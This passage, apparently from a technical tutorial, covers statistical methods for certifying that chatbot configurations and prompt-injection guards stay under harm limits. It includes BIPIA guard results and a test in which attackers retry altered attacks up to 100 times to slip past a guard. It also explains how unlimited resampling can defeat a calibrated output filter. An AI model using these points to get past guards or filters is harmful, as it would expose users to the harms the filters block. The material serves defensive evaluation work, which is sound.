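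Generating the outputs is the larger burden. Running 1,000 configurations on 3,500 queries requires 3.5 million outputs, compared with 70,000 for 20 prompts. Limits on rarer harms also require more queries. At β = 0.999, a configuration with no exceedances needs 9,899 queries to pass when 1,000 configurations are tested and 5,989 when 20 are tested.

### Testing in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction ignores how similar many of the configurations are. The same prompt at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.8 will probably produce similar exceedance counts, so the two tests hardly amount to two separate chances of a false pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend *fixed-sequence testing* when the operator has some idea of which configurations are safest. The operator:

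1. puts the configurations in order, safest first, without looking at the calibration data;
2. tests each in turn with the full failure probability δ;
3. stops at the first failure and certifies only the configurations before it.

No correction is necessary, however long the list is. To certify any configuration that truly breaks the limit, the procedure must certify the first such configuration in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. If that configuration fails, testing stops, so no later one can pass by luck. With 3,500 queries, each configuration in the sequence is allowed up to 236 exceedances, the same number as if it were the only one tested.

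The guarantee holds even if the order is wrong, though a bad order can make the procedure stop early. But system prompts have no natural order, and harm doesn't always rise with temperature, as explained in the section on collecting data.

An operator who trusts the order only within each prompt can test one sequence per prompt and divide δ among the sequences. In the example, each of the 20 prompts has a sequence of 50 decoding settings, ordered from the lowest temperature and top-p to the highest, and each test has a failure probability of δ/20. This allows 219 exceedances instead of 203.

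### Pareto testing

If there is no obvious order in which to test the configurations, the operator can learn one from separate data. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) splits the calibration set in two. Applied to a chatbot, the method uses the first part to estimate how harmful and how helpful each configuration is, then drops every configuration that another beats on both measures. The rest form the *Pareto frontier*, where a more helpful configuration is always more harmful too.

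The method then orders the configurations on the frontier, starting with the one for which the first part of the data gives the strongest evidence that it meets the limit. For a single VaR limit, this means sorting by the number of exceedances, fewest first. Each configuration is therefore a little riskier and a little more helpful than the one before. Fixed-sequence testing checks them in this order on the second part of the data until one fails, and the operator deploys the most helpful of those that passed.

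The second part must stay unused until then. The first part can be used freely, because the guarantee depends only on the second. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) uses the same split to tune a system that locates sounds.

Pareto testing also saves computation. With 1,000 queries for ordering and 2,500 for testing, the operator still generates a million outputs in the first stage, but a frontier of 15 configurations adds at most 37,500 in the second. A search algorithm can reduce the computation in the first stage too, by looking for the frontier without trying every configuration. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues got reasonable results from 50 evaluations on a problem with 6,480 configurations.

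The experiments concerned speed rather than harm. They adjusted how much of its computation BERT, a small language model, could skip when classifying texts, with a limit on the loss of accuracy. At a limit of 5 percentage points, Pareto testing cut the computation for movie reviews by a factor of 4.82, compared with 1.99 for a method that ordered all the configurations by estimated risk without considering computation. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, the factors were almost equal, at 2.18 and 2.15. A method that tested configurations without any correction broke the limit more often than the allowed 10% of the time.

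### When ordering beats the Bonferroni correction

The table compares the allowances for the 1,000 configurations, with 3,500 queries in total and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Queries in the test | Exceedances allowed | Share of the test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 3,500 | 203 | 5.80% |
| 20 sequences, one per prompt | 3,500 | 219 | 6.26% |
| One sequence, order learned from 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 165 | 6.60% |
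| One sequence, order known in advance | 3,500 | 236 | 6.74% |

All three sequence methods allow a larger share of exceedances than the Bonferroni correction, including the one that sets aside 1,000 queries to learn the order. But a configuration late in the sequence can be certified only if all the earlier ones pass. Suppose the frontier begins with ten configurations that all have a true rate of 6%, and the tenth is the most helpful. Each has about a 90% chance of passing its own test with 2,500 queries. If the results were independent, the procedure would certify the tenth only 36% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because the configurations are tested on the same queries.

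Under the Bonferroni correction, the tenth configuration's chance of passing doesn't depend on the other nine, and is 32% on a list of 1,000 and 75% on a list of 20. The correction is therefore the safer choice for a short list of unrelated prompts. Testing configurations in order makes more sense for a large grid, where many are clearly bad and neighbouring ones behave alike. This works best when the sequence is short and starts with configurations whose risk is well below the limit, so an operator with many configurations on the frontier should test only some of them.

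### Why rewriting a prompt breaks the guarantee

All of these methods need a list of configurations that doesn't depend on the calibration data used for testing, but in practice, people look at the outputs that failed and then improve the prompt. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) describe this as a general gap between statistical theory and practice, because the theory assumes that researchers choose their hypotheses before they see the data.

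Prompt A from the last section had 310 exceedances in 3,500 outputs. The operator could list the 310 queries that caused them in the prompt and tell the model to refuse them. The new prompt may then have no exceedances on the same calibration set, but the rate on new queries would still be close to 9%. Dividing δ by two to account for testing two prompts doesn't help, because the operator wrote the second prompt to fit these particular queries. Most rewriting is less blatant, but an automated optimiser with access to the failures can do much the same thing by accident.

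The simplest remedy is to use new queries for each version, but this is very wasteful. If the operator splits 3,500 queries into 20 batches for 20 rounds, each batch has 175. With a failure probability of δ/20 per round, a prompt passes only if it has at most 3 exceedances (1.7%), so hardly any prompt near the limit would pass.

A better remedy is to limit the feedback the search receives. Suppose an automated rewriter is told only whether each prompt passed. The first prompt is fixed, there are two possible second prompts (one for each result), four possible third prompts, and so on, which makes 1,048,575 possible prompts over 20 rounds. The calibration data determine which of these the rewriter writes, but the list itself doesn't depend on the data, so the Bonferroni correction can cover all of it. The allowance is then 182 exceedances, or 5.2%, which is strict but usable and far better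 than 1.7%.

### Guess-and-Check

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) developed Guess-and-Check, a more data-efficient version of this idea, in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. The method computes a guess from data that the search can use freely, and uses a protected part of the data mainly to confirm that guess. In their simulations, it gave more valid answers than using fresh batches once there were about 2,000 data points.

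Jawad and colleagues adapted Guess-and-Check to system prompts for a guard, the model from the last section that reads a text and blocks or allows it. For each new prompt, the procedure:

1. computes an upper bound on the share of missed attacks from the training data, and rejects the prompt if this bound is above the limit;
2. otherwise computes the same kind of bound from the protected attacks;
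3. if the protected bound is lower, reports the training bound, so that the search learns only that the check succeeded;
4. if it isn't, reports the protected miss rate rounded to a coarse grid, plus a margin, and counts a failed check.

A check fails when the prompt looked better on the training data than the protected data could confirm. A failed check reveals more than a successful one, so it uses up much more of δ. With δ = 0.10, the first check is allowed a failure probability of about 0.037, and the check after ten successes is allowed about 0.0003. If one of those ten had failed and the grid had steps of 0.05, the allowed probability would be 840 times smaller. The search stops when the remaining failure probability is too small for any valid answer.

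The failure probabilities along all possible histories of the search add up to at most δ. The guarantee therefore covers every prompt that the search certifies, even though nobody wrote the prompts in advance. The guarantee holds only if the search has no other access to the protected attacks, so it becomes invalid if an engineer reads a few of them and edits the prompt by hand.

### Fixed and adaptive search compared

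The selection procedure of Jawad and colleagues described in the last section, certified prompt search (CPS), tests a fixed pool of 20 prompts. Their second procedure, CRISP, starts from one simple prompt and runs for 20 rounds, with up to two rewrites in each. One rewrite changes the certified prompt that allows the most harmless texts, to try to allow more of them. The other changes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest attacks, to try to catch more. The rewriting model receives a few training examples of each kind of mistake. Guess-and-Check supplies the bounds.

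The missed-attack rate, like an exceedance rate, counts yes-or-no events, so it doesn't measure the severity tail. A missed attack that spoils the tone of a summary counts as much as one that leaks a password.

CPS found no prompt it could certify in 4 of the 12 prompt-injection settings, while CRISP found one in every setting. The table gives test results for BIPIA with both guard models and δ = 0.10. The pass rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard allows.

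| Guard | Miss-rate limit α | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: pass rate | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.10 | None certified | None certified | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 | None certified | None certified | 0.14 | 0.85 |
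| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

With GPT-4o-mini, CRISP's pass rate rose from 0.58 at α = 0.10 to 0.86 at α = 0.30, with all of the gain between 0.10 and 0.20. At the strictest limit, CPS had a much higher pass rate, 0.84. CRISP's prompt missed only 2% of attacks there, well below the limit, and blocked 42% of harmless texts. An operator with enough computing power could try CPS first and use CRISP only if CPS finds nothing, dividing δ between them.

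CRISP is conservative partly because Guess-and-Check requires a prompt to look safe on the training data as well as the protected data. With BIPIA's 301 training attacks and a limit of 0.20, a prompt could miss at most 47 attacks (16%) in the first check, and about 37 (12%) after ten successful checks. A larger training set would make this requirement less strict.

The comparison doesn't show that CRISP did better because of feedback from the protected data. CPS got its prompts from an optimiser that targeted high average accuracy and wasn't given the limit, while CRISP's rewriter received the limit with every request. CRISP could also test up to 41 prompts, compared with 20 for CPS. A fixed pool of 41 prompts, written from training data to stay below the limit, might have done as well and would have been simpler to test.

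Most of CRISP's improvement came early. In a longer run with GPT-5.4-mini on BIPIA at a limit of 0.20, the starting prompt failed, but the first rewrite passed and allowed 50% of harmless texts. That share rose to 82% after five rounds and 83% after ten, and another 30 rounds didn't produce a better choice.

Jawad and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of BIPIA, using GPT-4o-mini and ten rounds. At a limit of 0.20, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and the miss rate on test data was below the limit in all 49, averaging 0.09. At 0.30, CRISP produced a prompt that stayed below the limit in all 50 splits. This is better evidence than a single split, although the splits overlap because they come from the same pool of texts.

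They tested two tasks in which the guard reads a chatbot's responses, both with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of 0.30. Both procedures stayed below the limit. For responses that might leak a confidential system prompt, CPS allowed 78% of harmless responses and CRISP allowed 60%. For responses that might reveal private information, CPS allowed 97% and CRISP allowed 96%. Adaptive search had no advantage on either task because the fixed pool already contained a prompt that passed.

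The same approach should work for a chatbot with a VaR limit, counting outputs above α instead of missed attacks. The original Guess-and-Check handles the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it could also bound CVaR through the average excess over a fixed cut-off. Jawad and colleagues tested neither use, and their guard always used greedy decoding.

### Attackers who retry

A limit on the missed-attack rate applies to one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker with 20 attempts would get through at least once 88% of the time. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts using 30 attacks from BIPIA, each in up to 100 altered versions with changes such as scrambled letters or harmless padding. They counted an attack as successful if the guard allowed any version.

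In a test that the guarantee doesn't cover, with GPT-4o-mini as the guard, the CRISP prompt for α = 0.10 let through at most 7% of the attacks after 100 attempts. Prompts from GEPA and MIPROv2, two optimisers without a risk limit, let through 80% after 100 and 40 attempts respectively.

### Several limits at once

An operator who wants separate limits on toxicity and dangerous advice can test each configuration against both limits and certify it only if it passes both tests. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues prove that this needs no extra correction for the number of limits. A configuration that breaks a limit can be certified only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit, which happens with probability at most δ. In the last section, 20 prompts and two scorers led to a failure probability of δ/40 per test. If a prompt must pass both tests, δ/20 is enough, and δ/40 is needed only for separate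 claims about each scorer.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for several filters applied in a fixed order. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold determines the system's action, such as refusing or warning about uncertainty. Each action has a loss and a limit on its average. The method sets the thresholds one at a time, giving each the lowest value that keeps the average loss for its action within the limit, with small allowances for sampling error. Raising a threshold never increases the loss for its own action, so the method doesn't have to search a grid of threshold combinations.

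The operator has to define the costs carefully. In the paper's two-filter example, the costs are for refusing and for generating a new response, so the budgets limit how often the system intervenes, not how much harm gets through. Joshi and colleagues also ran a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels, in which they maximised helpfulness under two safety constraints and one on uncertainty. The measured risks were close to their targets.

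MultiRisk is less conservative than *Learn then Test* partly because it guarantees less. It controls expected losses, averaged over possible calibration sets as well as new prompts. An individual operator's thresholds may therefore exceed a budget, and MultiRisk states no limit δ on how often this happens. Even when the average loss is within budget, a few outputs can still be very harmful.

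## Setting an output filter so that human-rated harm stays below the limit

A certificate based on automated scores limits only what the scorer measures. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed *conformal distortion risk control* to limit harm as people would rate it. People can't rate every answer of a live chatbot, so the operator still filters outputs by automated score, but uses a calibration set with human ratings to choose the filter's threshold. "Conformal" methods use held-out data to add a guarantee to a model that has none. A "distortion risk" is any weighted average of the quantiles of the harm scores, such as VaR, CVaR or the mean.

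### From human ratings to a threshold

The operator first fixes α, β and δ, a list of thresholds to try, and the number m of outputs to sample per prompt. The operator then:

1. draws n calibration prompts and samples m outputs for each;
2. obtains an automated score and a human rating for every output;
3. for each threshold λ, keeps the outputs whose automated score is below λ and records the worst human rating among them, or zero if no output is left;
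4. computes an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the n recorded ratings for each λ;
5. goes through the thresholds from lowest to highest, stops at the first one whose bound is above α, and uses the threshold just before it.

In deployment, the system can show any output that passes the filter, such as the most helpful one, because no output in a set is rated more harmful than the worst one. If none passes, the system refuses.

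A higher threshold only adds outputs to each set, so neither the worst rating nor the true CVaR can fall as λ rises. The operator can end up with a threshold that breaks the limit only if the bound at the lowest such threshold is at or below α, which happens with probability at most δ. This is the same reasoning as in fixed-sequence testing, so the operator can try a thousand thresholds without a Bonferroni correction.

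Any of the three CVaR bounds from the earlier section can be used. The DKW and Berk-Jones bounds can't fall as λ rises, because they are averages of the sorted ratings, none of which can fall. The L-statistic bound adds a margin that sometimes shrinks as the ratings rise, so the bound can drop back below α at a threshold that is too high. Stopping at the first failure prevents the operator from choosing such a threshold.

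### An example with three prompts

Suppose the operator has three prompts with four outputs each. Each cell gives the automated score first and the human rating second.

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 / 0.0 | 0.10 / 0.1 | 0.25 / 0.0 | 0.45 / 0.2 |
| B | 0.15 / 0.1 | 0.32 / 0.0 | 0.35 / 0.6 | 0.70 / 0.3 |
| C | 0.28 / 0.2 | 0.50 / 0.9 | 0.65 / 0.4 | 0.75 / 0.8 |

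At λ = 0.4, the filter keeps three outputs for prompt B, and the worst of them has a human rating of 0.6. With β = 2/3, the tail is the worst third of the prompts, so the CVaR of the sample is the highest of the three prompts' recorded ratings.

| λ | Worst rating, A | Worst rating, B | Worst rating, C | Sample CVaR, β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 (no output left) | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
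| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the limit is 0.25 and we ignore sampling error, the operator chooses λ = 0.3. In practice the last column would hold upper bounds, and with only three prompts the DKW and Berk-Jones bounds would be 1 at every threshold.

The filter at 0.3 keeps 5 of the 12 outputs. It discards prompt B's second output, which people rated as harmless, because a much worse output has nearly the same automated score. If the automated scores had matched the human ratings exactly, the operator could have kept all 7 outputs rated 0.2 or lower, with the same CVaR of 0.2.

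### What a poor scorer costs

Chen and colleagues prove their guarantee without assuming any agreement between the automated scores and human ratings. The operator uses the scores only to select which outputs to keep, and uses the human ratings to set how strict the filter is. If the scorer gives low scores to many harmful outputs, their human ratings raise the CVaR at low thresholds, and the operator ends up with a stricter filter. The scorer must be independent of the calibration data, so the operator can't train it on the same ratings.

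In an extreme case, the scorer gives every output a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose that for any prompt 5% of the model's outputs have a harm rating of 1 and the rest 0, and that the operator samples 32 outputs per prompt, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.90. The CVaR stays within the limit if at most 1.5% of the sets contain a harmful output that passes. Even with unlimited calibration data, this requires a threshold of about 0.0094, which discards more than 99% of all outputs, whereas a perfect scorer would discard only the harmful 5%. The chatbot then refuses about 74% of prompts because none of their 32 outputs pass.

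Chen and colleagues measure a filter's efficiency by the number of outputs the model has to generate for each answer. They suggest sampling outputs one at a time until one passes. If an output for a given prompt passes with probability q, this takes 1/q outputs on average, so the expected number of outputs per answer is the average of 1/q over all prompts.

A few difficult prompts can dominate the average number of outputs generated per answer. Suppose outputs pass 90% of the time for half of the prompts and 10% of the time for the other half. The overall pass rate is 50%, which suggests two outputs per answer, but the actual average is (1.1 + 10)/2, or about 5.6. If one prompt in 1,000 has a pass rate of one in 10,000, those prompts alone add 10 outputs to the average.

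### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They generated 40 outputs per prompt with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95.

They kept at most 32 of the 40 outputs for each prompt. Following *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), which builds sets of varied, plausible answers, they dropped outputs to which the model assigned low probability and outputs that shared too many words with one already in the set. The cut-off for low probability was the median, so this filter alone would remove about half of the outputs.

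The experiments used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the other 40% for testing, with δ = 0.05, β at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and α from 0.15 to 0.35. On average over repeated random splits, all three bounds kept the CVaR on the test prompts below the limit. The L-statistic version came closest to the limit and needed the fewest outputs per answer. Its advantage grew with β because the other two bounds became more conservative further into the tail. At β = 0.9, the floor on the DKW bound described earlier is above the strictest limit, so no threshold could pass at that limit.

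The results for VaR were similar, with the L-statistic version almost exactly at the limit.

The paper reports averages and standard errors, but not how often harm exceeded the limit across splits. A 5% failure rate would also be hard to check with only 15 splits. A method that failed 10% of the time would show no failures in 15 independent splits about one time in five, and these splits overlap, so they provide less evidence than independent ones would.

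In their 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues used the L-statistic version as a baseline with a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. They calibrated it on 1,000 samples with α = 0.10 and β = 0.85. The threshold was so low that the CVaR stayed well below the limit, which means the filter discarded far more than it had to.

### Rank correlation and cost

To vary the scorer's quality, Chen and colleagues retrained Detoxify on only the most and least toxic comments in its training data, using 15%, 30% or 70% of them. They compared the retrained models with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scorers put all outputs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The three correlations were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

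The number of outputs per answer fell as the correlation rose, for every β and for both VaR and CVaR. The paper gives these numbers only in charts, so an operator can't easily use them to estimate how many outputs they would need.

A scorer's rank correlation with human ratings is only a rough guide to how many harmless outputs a filter will discard, because it depends mostly on how the scorer orders the many harmless outputs. Suppose a scorer always ranks the most harmful 5% of outputs above the rest but orders the outputs within each group at random. Its rank correlation with the human ratings is only about 0.14, yet a filter using it could remove exactly that 5%. Another scorer could have a correlation of 0.9 and still give low scores to a few of the worst outputs. Operators should compare scorers by how many harmless outputs the filter discards with each one when it meets the limit.

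### Ratings without people

In both this experiment and the follow-up, Detoxify's scores stood in for human ratings. The proof holds for any ratings, so this substitution doesn't weaken the test of the statistics, but it makes the evidence about cost much weaker.

The automated scorer started out as the same Detoxify model that supplied the ratings, so the two probably miss many of the same harms. Both would give a low score to a polite answer with dangerous advice. Human raters would give that answer a high harm rating despite its low automated score, so the operator would need a stricter filter. The guarantee would still hold, but the chatbot might refuse or retry far more often than in the experiment.

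Detoxify also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas people make mistakes and disagree with each other. Recording only the worst of many ratings magnifies these errors. If raters mistakenly give 1% of harmless outputs the maximum rating, a set of 32 harmless outputs has a 27% chance of including at least one such mistake. At β = 0.90, the CVaR would then be 1 even if the model never produced a harmful output. The operator can reduce this problem by averaging several people's ratings for each output, as Jigsaw did for its comments, but this requires several times as many ratings.

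With 6,000 calibration prompts and up to 32 outputs each, people would already have to rate up to 192,000 outputs, most of them harmless. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* that unsafe outputs from a well-aligned model can be too rare to appear in any feasible number of samples. The next section covers ways to manage with fewer ratings.

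### The retry gap

If none of the m outputs for a prompt passes the filter during calibration, the operator records zero harm, as if the system had refused. The paper's suggested deployment rule instead keeps sampling until an output passes, so the system never refuses. The proof covers only answers chosen from those m outputs.

With unlimited retries, the guarantee does depend on the quality of the scorer, and it can fail with the random scorer. Its scores have nothing to do with harm, so the outputs that pass are a random selection of the model's outputs, and 5% of them are harmful at any threshold. Sampling until one passes therefore gives the same CVaR as having no filter, 0.05/0.10 = 0.50. But the calibration procedure certifies a threshold of about 0.0094 for a limit of 0.15, because most of the sets left after filtering are empty and count as harmless.

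The same thing can happen with a very good scorer. Suppose 10% of prompts lead the model to produce only harmful outputs, rated 1, and the scorer catches 99.9% of those outputs. The other prompts always get a harmless output that passes. With 32 outputs per prompt, about 3% of the harmful prompts have an output that passes the filter, so the CVaR at 0.90 is about 0.03. If the system retries without limit, every one of the harmful prompts eventually gets a harmful answer.

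| Retry rule | Prompts that get a harmful answer | CVaR, β = 0.90 | Outputs generated per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32 outputs, then refuse | 0.3% | 0.03 | 4 |
| Up to 1,000 outputs, then refuse | 6.3% | 0.63 | 64 |
| No limit | 10% | 1.00 | 101 |

Collecting more calibration prompts wouldn't help, because the calibration measures the risk of the first rule in the table correctly.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar effect in programming. They had models write solutions to coding tasks until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked the accepted solutions with a more thorough set. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for Code Llama. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts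 were mostly on hard tasks, where a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong. When a wrong solution was counted as doing four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues can't show how large the gap is for toxicity. The test prompts had only 40 outputs each, so the results leave out any answer that a user would have received on the 41st try or later. If none of a prompt's 40 outputs passes, its estimated pass rate is zero and its estimated cost is infinite. The researchers don't explain in the paper how they handled such prompts.

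An operator can limit the size of the gap without any human ratings. Let u be the share of prompts for which none of the first m outputs passes. Unlimited retries change the answer only for these prompts, and at worst all of the new answers have a rating of 1. Hence:

CVaR with unlimited retries ≤ α + u/(1 − β)

At β = 0.90, a u of 1% can raise the CVaR by up to 0.10. In the table's example, u is 9.7%, so the gap can reach 0.97, which is the difference between the first and last rows. The gap may be much smaller in practice, because the worst rating in a set usually overstates the harm of the one answer the system shows.

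### Capping the retries

The simplest fix is to refuse if none of the first m outputs passes the filter. Any output that the model returns is then one of m outputs sampled in the same way as in calibration, so its harm rating can't exceed the highest rating among them, and the original guarantee applies. The guarantee also holds with a cap below m, but not with a higher one. In their follow-up, Chen and colleagues state explicitly that if the filter rejects every candidate, the model gives no answer and the loss is zero.

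Deployment also has to use the same candidate filters as calibration. The 2025 experiment left outputs with a low probability under the model out of the sets, so nobody rated them. The paper's deployment rule checks only the automated score, so it could show users many outputs of this kind. The operator can avoid this by building each set exactly as in calibration and stopping at the first candidate that passes.

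The cap also limits how many outputs the model generates. If each output passes the filter with probability q, the average per prompt is (1 − (1 − q)^m)/q, which is never more than m. A larger m means fewer refusals at a given threshold, but it also raises the worst rating in each set and so usually requires a lower threshold. The operator has to choose m before calibrating, ideally using prompts that are not in the calibration set. Similarly, for question answering, *SAFER* (2025) picks the smallest number of samples that keeps an upper bound on the share of questions without an acceptable answer within the limit. It abstains if no number up to a maximum is enough.

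With a fixed cap, the operator only needs to record, for each threshold, the rating of the output that the system would have shown, not the worst rating. That output is the first of the m outputs that passes, and if none passes, the rating is zero. The rating can fall as λ rises, because a higher threshold may let through an earlier and milder output. The guarantee still holds if the list of thresholds is fixed and the bound at each one is valid, because fixed-sequence testing doesn't require the risk to rise along the sequence.

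This version may allow a higher threshold, because a bound on the worst of many outputs is often very loose, as the section on collecting data explained. It also needs fewer human ratings, because the system would show a given output at some threshold only if its automated score is lower than those of all earlier outputs for the same prompt. In a set of 32, about four outputs on average meet this condition. The guarantee covers only the first passing output, so the operator can't choose among the passing outputs later.

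Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, deal with difficult prompts by making refusal one of the possible outputs. Their system in effect refuses with a 10% chance before each try, and otherwise samples an output and checks its score. It refuses 10% of the time if every output passes, and about 99% of the time if only one in 1,000 does. It needs at most 10 tries on average.

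Their method controls the average rate of answers with false claims, not the tail of a harm score. They calibrated it on 20 outputs per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, for biographies and mathematics problems, and the error rate stayed within the target at every level. A stricter filter can raise the average loss among the outputs that pass, because it may remove a correct answer and leave a wrong one. To account for this, they replace the estimated loss at each threshold with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. If the system samples new outputs in deployment, their guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration outputs per prompt. The hard cap does not need this limit, as long as the bound on the CVaR is valid for the number of prompts.

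Operators who don't want the chatbot to refuse can keep unlimited retries if they set α far enough below the limit to cover the gap. For a limit of 0.15 at β = 0.90, an operator could calibrate the filter with α = 0.10 and then check on new prompts that u is at most 0.5%, which adds at most 0.05. This check needs only automated scores, and a binomial count gives an exact bound on u. The two steps should split δ, for example equally. If u is higher, the operator can increase m and recalibrate on new data, or let the chatbot refuse some prompts.

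## Combining many automated scores with few human ratings

Calibrating a filter on human ratings alone could mean paying people to rate up to 192,000 outputs, by the last section's calculation. Suppose an operator uses one configuration to generate one output for each of 50,500 prompts. An automated scorer has scored every output, and people have rated 500 of them, chosen at random. An output counts as harmful if its human rating is above α. If people rated every output, 4% would count as harmful, but the scorer flags half of these and no others.

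If the operator trusts the scorer, the harm rate appears to be 2%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.1% because there are so many scores. Pooling the two kinds of data hardly changes this. The 500 ratings contain about 20 harmful outputs and the 50,000 unrated outputs contain about 1,000 flagged ones, so the pooled rate is 1,020/50,500, or 2.02%. Adding more automated scores narrows the bound but doesn't correct the error in the estimate.

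Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed this failure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They pooled a few true labels with a classifier's predicted labels for the remaining images. A predicted label never gave a higher loss than the true one, so the pooled loss was too low and the calibrated system exceeded its error limit.

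Using only the 500 human ratings is valid but ignores the information in the automated scores. If 20 of the rated outputs are harmful, the exact upper bound on the harmful rate is 5.8%. A CVaR at β = 0.90 would depend on the 50 highest ratings.

### Correcting the scorer's tail with QuEst

Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, combine the two kinds of data for VaR, CVaR and other measures built from quantiles. Earlier methods of this type covered averages and single quantiles, but not CVaR. Write H for the tail measure of the human ratings and S for the same measure of the automated scores. With n rated and N unrated outputs, the estimate is

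H(rated) + w × (S(unrated) − S(rated))

When the weight w is 1, the estimate is the scorer's tail on the unrated outputs plus the difference between the human tail and the scorer's tail on the rated ones. When w is 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings.

Suppose the CVaR of the 500 human ratings is 0.30. The scorer's CVaR is 0.22 on the same outputs and 0.20 on the other 50,000. The rated sample therefore seems slightly more harmful than the population, so the estimate should be slightly lower than 0.30. With w = 0.69, it is 0.30 − 0.69 × (0.22 − 0.20), or about 0.286.

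The best weight is the one that minimises the variance of the estimate:

w = Cov(H, S) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(S))

Both H and S here come from the rated outputs, and the covariance describes how they would vary together over repeated samples of size n. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var(H) × (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

where r is the correlation between H and S. For CVaR, the operator can estimate r by replacing the scores below the VaR with the VaR in both lists, as for the L-statistic bound, and computing the ordinary correlation between them. Agreement on the many harmless outputs therefore doesn't count.

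| Correlation r | Reduction in variance | Human ratings that would be equally precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 549 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 664 |
| 0.7 | 48.5% | 971 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 2,525 |

The table uses n = 500 and N = 50,000. A correlation of 0.7 makes the 500 ratings as informative as nearly 1,000, but it narrows the margin by only 28%, because the margin depends on the square root of the variance. In the example, if the human CVaR has a standard error of 0.040, the upper bound falls from 0.366 to about 0.333. Collecting more automated scores would hardly help, since even 10,000 would reduce the variance by 47% at r = 0.7.

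An operator who already filters outputs should probably use a different scorer for this correction than for the filter. Outputs that pass the filter all have low scores from the filter's scorer, so those scores are likely to be a poor guide to which of these outputs people would find harmful.

Deng and colleagues also propose a version that can weight the scorer's quantiles differently from the human ones. This could help if, for example, the scorer's top 20% of outputs predicts the human top 10% better than its own top 10% does. This version reduced error on artificial data and on gene-expression data with few true labels, but made little difference on opinion polls.

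### The language-model experiments

Deng and colleagues used QuEst to estimate the average toxicity of the worst 25% of responses from each of eight chatbots with at most 9 billion parameters. The prompts were 20,000 from Anthropic's red-team set. They treated scores from Llama 3.1 70B as the truth and used scores from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as a substitute that takes less compute. Each of the 1,000 trials combined a small sample of the 70B scores with 2,000 of the 8B scores.

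For Mistral 7B, the chatbot the paper covers in detail, QuEst had a smaller average error than the expensive scores alone. It also ranked the eight chatbots more accurately. It generally helped more when the two scorers agreed more closely. The paper gives these results only in charts.

In the other experiment, Qwen2 7B summarised news articles, and the same two Llama models scored the summaries for coherence, relevance and consistency. The researchers used 100 scores from the model that needs more compute and 10,000 from the one that needs less. From these they estimated the average score of the worst 20% of summaries on each criterion, and built a joint 90% confidence region for the three averages.

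| Confidence region | Volume, expensive scores only | Volume, QuEst | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate intervals | 0.0157 | 0.0104 | −34% |
| One joint region | 0.00555 | 0.00517 | −7% |

Measuring the gain by three-dimensional volume makes it look larger than it is in each dimension. The 34% reduction in volume means that each interval was about 13% narrower, and the 7% reduction means about 2% narrower.

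Neither experiment used human ratings. The experiments show that a large model's scores can correct a small model's, which reduces computation. But the two models' scores may match each other much more closely than either matches human ratings, as with Detoxify and its retrained versions.

The confidence intervals also rest on a normal approximation, so their coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples. Deng and colleagues checked the coverage of 95% intervals on satellite estimates of wealth, gene expression and opinion polls, with 100 to 1,000 true labels, and found it adequate. But they tested nothing more extreme than the average of the top 20%. At β = 0.99, the tail is the top 1%, or only five of 500 ratings.

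QuEst has the same weakness as the L-statistic bound when harms are rare. If people rate all 500 outputs as harmless, the weight w and the upper bound are both 0, even if the scorer flags a thousand of the unrated outputs.

### The noisy-judge test

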